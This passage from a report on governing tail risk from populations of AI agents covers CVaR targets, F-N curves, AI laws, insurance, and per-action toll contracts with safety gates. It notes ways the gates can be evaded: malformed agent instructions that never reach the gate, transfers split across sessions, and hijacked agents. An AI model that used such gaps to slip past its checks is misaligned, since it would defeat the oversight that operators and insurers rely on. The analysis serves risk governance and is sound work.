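Another correction is to measure the tail across people instead of years. The average yearly loss of the 5% of people who lose most would draw attention to the claimants, whose losses recur every year. But this measure can miss common failures, for the same reason that harm per agent does, so an overseer who cares about both problems would have to track both tails. Reducing rare failures also helps poor people, since a week without payments is hardest on those with no savings.

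### Mixed rules

An overseer can combine targets. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people think a society should distribute income. Most participants preferred the highest average income subject to a floor below which nobody could fall, rejecting both the highest average alone and a rule that puts the worst-off first. The equivalent for agents is to minimise mean harm while keeping CVaR below a cap.

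The rules an overseer can use depend on what it knows about how likely the outcomes are. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes between having numerical probabilities, knowing only which outcomes are more likely than others, and knowing neither. For deep uncertainty, Legal Planet's *Cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) suggests methods including α-maxmin, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, with weight α on the worst.

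In the opening example, segmentation has a mean of 11 million dollars, 2 million more than that of spot checks, but its 95% CVaR is 55 million lower. The last column gives the settings at which spot checks would still be the better choice.

| Rule | What the overseer has to know | Spot checks beat segmentation if |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean, with the 95% CVaR under a cap | Probabilities and sizes of harms, including rare ones, and an acceptable cap | the cap is 85 million or more |
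| Lowest sum of the mean and w times the 95% CVaR | The same probabilities and sizes, and how much tail harm is worth one dollar of mean harm | w is below 0.036 |
| Lowest mean at the least favourable probability in a range | A range for the probability of a common failure, and the size of the harm | the top of the range is below 3.3% |
| α-maxmin | The best and worst outcomes, and a value for α | α is below 0.033 |
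| Lowest mean, with the worst case under a cap | Probabilities of harms, a complete list of the worst scenarios, and an acceptable cap | the cap is 205 million or more |

A cap is easier to explain than a weight, but it allows harm just below the limit and forbids harm just above it. A weight avoids that jump, but the overseer has to justify how much average harm to accept for a given reduction in tail harm. Both rules include CVaR, so both have the problem of changing plans. A cap on the worst case needs no probabilities for the disasters it rules out, so it suits irreversible actions that engineers can make impossible.

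The CVaR cap seems to require the most knowledge, because it depends on the probability of events that may never have happened. An overseer can manage with less by calculating how high that probability could be before each option exceeds the cap, much like the break-even analysis that Sunstein recommends when regulators know only a range of possible benefits. With a cap of 50 million dollars, spot checks are enough only if the yearly chance of a common failure is below about 1.1%, release testing if the chance before testing is no more than 2%, and segmentation if it is no more than 4%. An overseer whose experts give estimates between 1.5% and 4% can therefore choose segmentation without deciding which expert is right.

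## How laws, standards and insurers set the target

Laws and contracts rarely mention the mean or CVaR, but we can infer a target from their numbers. Industrial safety regulators have long limited how often accidents of each size may happen, which restricts the whole tail. A law that specifies an amount of damage but no probability is closer to a worst-case list, and AI laws so far resemble this type.

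### Frequency and consequence in industrial safety

An F-N curve shows how often accidents at a site would kill N or more people. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency, F, usually both on logarithmic scales. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and ask the operator to keep the site's curve below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, gives the general formula:

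F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the line has a slope of −α on the chart. At a slope of −1, which TU Delft calls risk-neutral, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. At −2, which is risk-averse, they must be 100 times rarer.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took this point from ministers' judgement that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable. For chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a line with a slope of −1 through it, so C is 50/5,000, or 0.01. The Dutch line for hazardous facilities had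 C = 0.001 and a slope of −2.

| Deaths | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

If a plant's only possible serious accident would kill 50 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the plant's risk is half the British limit and 250 times the Dutch limit.

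These lines have the same form as a Pareto tail, with α as the tail index. Adding up F(N) over every N gives the expected number of deaths a year. On the British line, if no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. Raising the maximum to 10,000 adds about 0.023, as does each further tenfold increase. The Dutch sum is about 0.0016 however large the maximum is. A slope of −1 therefore limits mean harm only if there is also a cap on the size of the worst accident.

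The British guidance similarly converted a criterion that began as a point in the tail into a limit on the mean. It set the boundary at a "potential loss of life", meaning expected deaths, of 75,000, which matches the sum above if the unit is deaths per million years. HSE told its inspectors to rely on expected deaths because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra mathematical weight.

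Operators below the limit still have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance values preventing one statistical death at about 1.65 million pounds and mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10. A measure that prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year is worth 16,500 pounds a year, but an operator close to the limit might have to spend up to 165,000 pounds a year on it. The ratio rises with the site's existing risk, not with the number of people one accident could kill.

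### Where the Dutch line came from, and what replaced it

The strict Dutch line is consistent with a national budget for deaths. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the expected number of deaths a year, plus three standard deviations, to 100β, where β is lower for risks that people do not choose. TU Delft shows how to divide this budget among Nₐ independent sites:

C = (100β / (3√Nₐ))²

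With β = 0.03 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the value in the Dutch line.

The formula uses a square root because independent accidents partly average out. If all 1,000 sites failed together, their standard deviations would add, and Nₐ would replace √Nₐ. C would then be 0.000001, so each site would have to be 1,000 times safer to keep the same national total. A regulator who divided a budget for harm among AI deployments would have to make the same correction if all the deployments ran on one model.

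Neither country treated its line as a firm limit. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines, and its later guidance for chemical sites told inspectors not to enforce risk reductions where the only concern was accidents with many deaths. Dutch municipalities also had discretion, as Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explains. The firm Dutch limit was on individual risk, at one in a million a year for a person always at the same spot.

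The Netherlands has since moved away from F-N curves. According to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, the Environment Act, in force since 2024, no longer requires authorities to calculate the curve, but they must still consider the chance that ten or more people die. They can do this with "attention areas" around each hazard. In the 2020 plans, the edge of an area was the greatest distance at which an incident could kill people indoors, counting only incidents with a yearly probability above one in a billion. This is a worst-case target that excludes extremely unlikely events. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving attributes the change to an evaluation which found that the curve did not fit the way officials and residents think about risk. An overseer who reports CVaR to a board or a parliament could find that it doesn't fit the way members think about risk either.

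Both countries also applied their lines to one site at a time. HSE might count all the chemical units that one company controls in one place as a single industrial activity. TU Delft uses cars to illustrate the limits of measuring risk per unit. In its example, each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand of these cars would kill one person a century, while ten million would kill 100 people a year, although each car is equally safe.

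### Thresholds in AI laws

California's law on frontier AI, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which the model does something on a short list, including giving expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons and, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports, carrying out autonomous cyberattacks and acts such as murder. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

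The threshold of about 50 people resembles the British one, but California attaches no frequency to it. A developer that halved the probability of a catastrophe would still have a catastrophic risk under the law, unless the risk became too remote to be foreseeable and material. Release testing in the opening example showed the same weakness of a worst-case target. The missing probability matters less here than it would in a hard limit, because the law uses the definition to decide what developers must assess and disclose and does not ban every model that poses such a risk.

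The common failure in the opening example would not qualify, because it costs 210 million dollars in total, well under a billion. Even a faulty update that cost two billion dollars in refund errors would probably fall outside the definition, because refund errors are not on the list. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its "large developer" category starts at 500 million dollars of annual revenue, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Neither test depends on how many agents run on a model or how they are connected.

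New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a similar design, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers' own thresholds can be much higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It sets thresholds for what a model can do, such as how much it could help an attacker, but not for how often harm may occur.

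The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty or damage threshold. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale along the value chain, and significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A common shock also spreads at scale, so this definition is closer to this report's concerns than California's is. But the Act's duties fall on the provider of each model. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet those duties, and it lets them define their own tiers of systemic risk and decide which are acceptable. Two providers could therefore follow the Code with different targets.

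*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clear role. All three assumptions are harder to sustain when agents interact. For example, an agent's risk may change when another company's agent starts sending it messages, even if nobody has altered either agent. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but the paper points out that many fall outside the high-risk category, which carries most of the obligations. The EU has delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

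| Rule | Size of harm | Frequency | Unit | Closest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British guideline | 50 or more deaths | At most 1 in 5,000 a year | One industrial activity | One point in the tail |
| Former Dutch line | Any number of deaths, N | At most 0.001/N² a year | One facility | The whole tail |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None | One incident involving a frontier model | Worst case |
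| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | One model's capabilities | Worst case |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No number | None | One general-purpose model | Left to providers |

### Guidance on interacting agents

Official guidance deals with interaction more directly than the laws do, but sets no limit. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents lists ten principles. The sixth, multi-agent stability, concerns failures that arise from interaction even when each agent works as intended. Under this principle, developers should analyse how errors spread and accumulate, and how shared components might cause agents to fail at the same time. Deployers should test agents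 together even if each has passed its own safety tests. Controls for the whole system, and tests across deployments that share a model, are a shared responsibility.

An overseer who followed this guidance would look for tail harm, because correlated and compounding failures produce it. But the guidance doesn't specify a measure, level or acceptable amount, so two overseers could follow it and still rank spot checks and segmentation differently.

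Some of the practices that Casper and Mindermann describe do imply a target. The security organisation OWASP recommends fixed caps on how far a failure can spread, and Anthropic's system for managing agents limits how many agents can run in one session and how many times a task can be passed on. If an agent may delegate to five others, and each of those may delegate to five more, which cannot delegate further, one task can involve at most 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. Such a cap limits the worst case without anyone estimating a probability. It does not limit the number of sessions, so 1,000 sessions that follow the same bad instruction could still involve 31,000 agents.

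In the Australian government's August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consider who is in a position to act in three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but deliberately make no policy recommendations.

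The choice of target also depends on these tiers. A firm that runs all the agents can measure total harm and estimate its CVaR. In a marketplace, the operator could require each firm to report the CVaR of its own losses, then use the sum as an upper bound on the CVaR of their combined losses. That bound would leave out any harm that no firm counted. On the open internet, nobody can require these reports, so the remaining options are caps on individual agents and rules for the infrastructure they share.

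### Harm assembled from many small actions

Suppose a wave of bad payments comes from agents at 50 firms, running on several companies' models. Each firm's agents make 1,000 payments of $40,000, so each firm causes $40 million of harm and the total is $2 billion. Each firm is far below California's billion-dollar threshold, but the agents together have caused twice that amount of harm.

Whether the law would count this harm depends partly on its cause. A court could plausibly treat the thefts as a single incident if an attacker used one exploit against all 50 firms in an afternoon, but that would be much harder to argue if the agents were reacting to one another over several weeks. Any single model's contribution might also be too small to matter. Gardhouse and colleagues call the division of responsibility among developers, providers and deployers the "many-hands problem", and argue that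 disclosure duties on providers do not solve it.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold of 30 million dollars would catch every firm in this example, but would miss the same two billion dollars spread over 100 firms. It would also catch many isolated accidents that pose no wider danger.

A better solution would be an F-N curve for the whole population, with dollars in place of deaths. A regulator could limit how often all the firms' agents together may cause more than 100 million dollars of harm within a month, and how often they may cause more than a billion. This would restrict tail harm whether it came from one large failure or thousands of small ones. Its main weakness is that firms would have to report losses in a common format, with enough detail to trace a shared cause. The regulator would also have to decide what to require of each firm once the total was too high,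 and the Dutch formula shows how much that depends on whether failures coincide.

### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

Insurers have a commercial reason to care about the same problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 firms a policy that pays up to a million dollars, and each firm has a 2% chance of a full claim each year. The average payout is 20 million dollars a year, but if all the firms depend on one model and fail together, the insurer has a 2% chance of paying a billion dollars in any year. Premiums based only on the average would fall far short of covering that loss.

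Insurers can respond by excluding AI altogether. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers can also separate correlated losses from the rest. Since 2021, Chubb has offered cyber policies with separate limits and deductibles for "widespread events", such as an attack through software that many companies use. Similar wording would suit a failure in a shared AI model.

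An exclusion or a cap reduces the insurer's worst case, but not the population's. The policyholder bears the loss above the cap until its money runs out, and the victims bear the rest. If a faulty model update causes ten million dollars of harm at each of the 1,000 firms, the policies pay one billion dollars and leave nine billion uncovered. An overseer who measured harm by insured losses would miss most of the tail harm.

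Governments can take on part of the excess. The US government pays most of insurers' terrorism losses above a deductible, up to a yearly limit. Carpenter and colleagues use this programme's invented attack scenarios as a model for estimating AI losses. A similar scheme for AI would protect victims better, but it would weaken firms' incentive to avoid depending on the same model unless the government charged them for it.

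### A price for each action

A more ambitious idea is to insure each action before an agent takes it. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging a toll for every action with outside effects, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database:

toll = risk if the agent takes the action − risk if it takes the safe default

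The safe default is the least committing version of the same action. For "send email" it is "save draft", and for "pay invoice" it is a draft payment that waits for approval. The contract sets these defaults in advance, so an operator cannot choose a flattering comparison later.

Recalculating an ordinary CVaR at each step can produce inconsistent plans, as in the example of the overseer who cancelled protection and bought it back. Chen therefore calculates risk backwards from the final outcome, using the entropic measure as the standard choice. Suppose a payment of 100,000 dollars has a 1% chance of being fraudulent and drafting it carries no risk. The expected loss is 1,000 dollars. With harm in thousands of dollars, the toll is about 1,700 dollars at θ = 0.01 and 18,100 at θ = 0.05, so it depends heavily on the aversion to large losses that θ sets in the contract. If losses have a heavy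 tail with no cap, the entropic measure is infinite and the insurer cannot quote a price.

Each agent starts with a budget. A gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers the decision to a person. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a companion paper, compares this to an insurer setting aside a reserve for each small exposure. If there is a 99% probability that all the cautious estimates hold, there is at least a 99% probability that total tolls stay within the budget. The budget limits measured risk rather than losses, so an action with a toll of 1,700 dollars can still lose 100,000 dollars.

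Chen proves that an irreversible action carries an extra charge above zero, under at least one plausible model of the environment, if it can cause a loss that no later step can fully repair and the risk measure registers that loss. But the capital required for all the agent's permissions together rises only if the new action is riskier than the riskiest one already allowed. If an agent can already take an action with a measured risk of five million dollars, adding an irreversible one with a risk of three million leaves the requirement unchanged. The requirement is therefore a form of worst-case target, and it does not measure the combined loss if both actions go wrong.

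### Preventing operators from gaming the price

If large actions cost disproportionately more, operators have a reason to split them up. The contract prevents this by charging for cumulative exposure. Suppose the total toll in dollars is E²/10, where E is the amount transferred so far in thousands of dollars. One transfer of 100,000 dollars costs 1,000 dollars. Ten transfers of 10,000 dollars also cost 1,000 dollars in total, because the toll rises from 10 dollars for the first to 190 dollars for the last. If the count restarted with each session, making those ten transfers in separate sessions would cost only 100 dollars.

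*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) closes that loophole by adding up exposure across all the sessions, subsidiaries and proxy agents that one operator controls. The proof holds only if the insurer can see who controls what, which may be difficult when an operator can create a new agent or account in seconds.

Two other clauses deal with less obvious tricks. If an agent produces malformed instructions, they never reach the gate, so the agent looks safe and the operator pays no toll. In one test, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced malformed instructions about 36% of the time. If a failure avoids an average toll of 50 dollars but loses the operator 20 dollars of value and costs another 10, the operator gains 20 dollars each time, and a fee of at least 20 dollars per failure removes the incentive. An operator might also declare a reliable model and run a cheaper,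 less reliable one. If this saves 10,000 dollars and the insurer has a 5% chance of detecting it, the penalty has to be at least 200,000 dollars to remove the incentive.

The contract resists only these and a few other known methods of gaming it. Chen stresses that safety failures can still happen under such a contract, for example when an outsider hijacks an agent whose operator has followed every rule. The insurer also needs a margin in its prices, a cap on payouts or reinsurance in case losses exceed its estimates.

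For a population of agents, the bigger gap is that the contract adds up exposure only across agents under common control. If ten unrelated firms each make one 10,000-dollar transfer in the example above, they pay 100 dollars in total instead of 1,000, even if all ten agents run on the same model and would fail on the same day. An insurer that covered all ten could add a charge for shared dependence, based on how much of its total exposure relies on each model. Firms that had done nothing wrong individually would pay it, but it would give them a reason to care which models other firms use.
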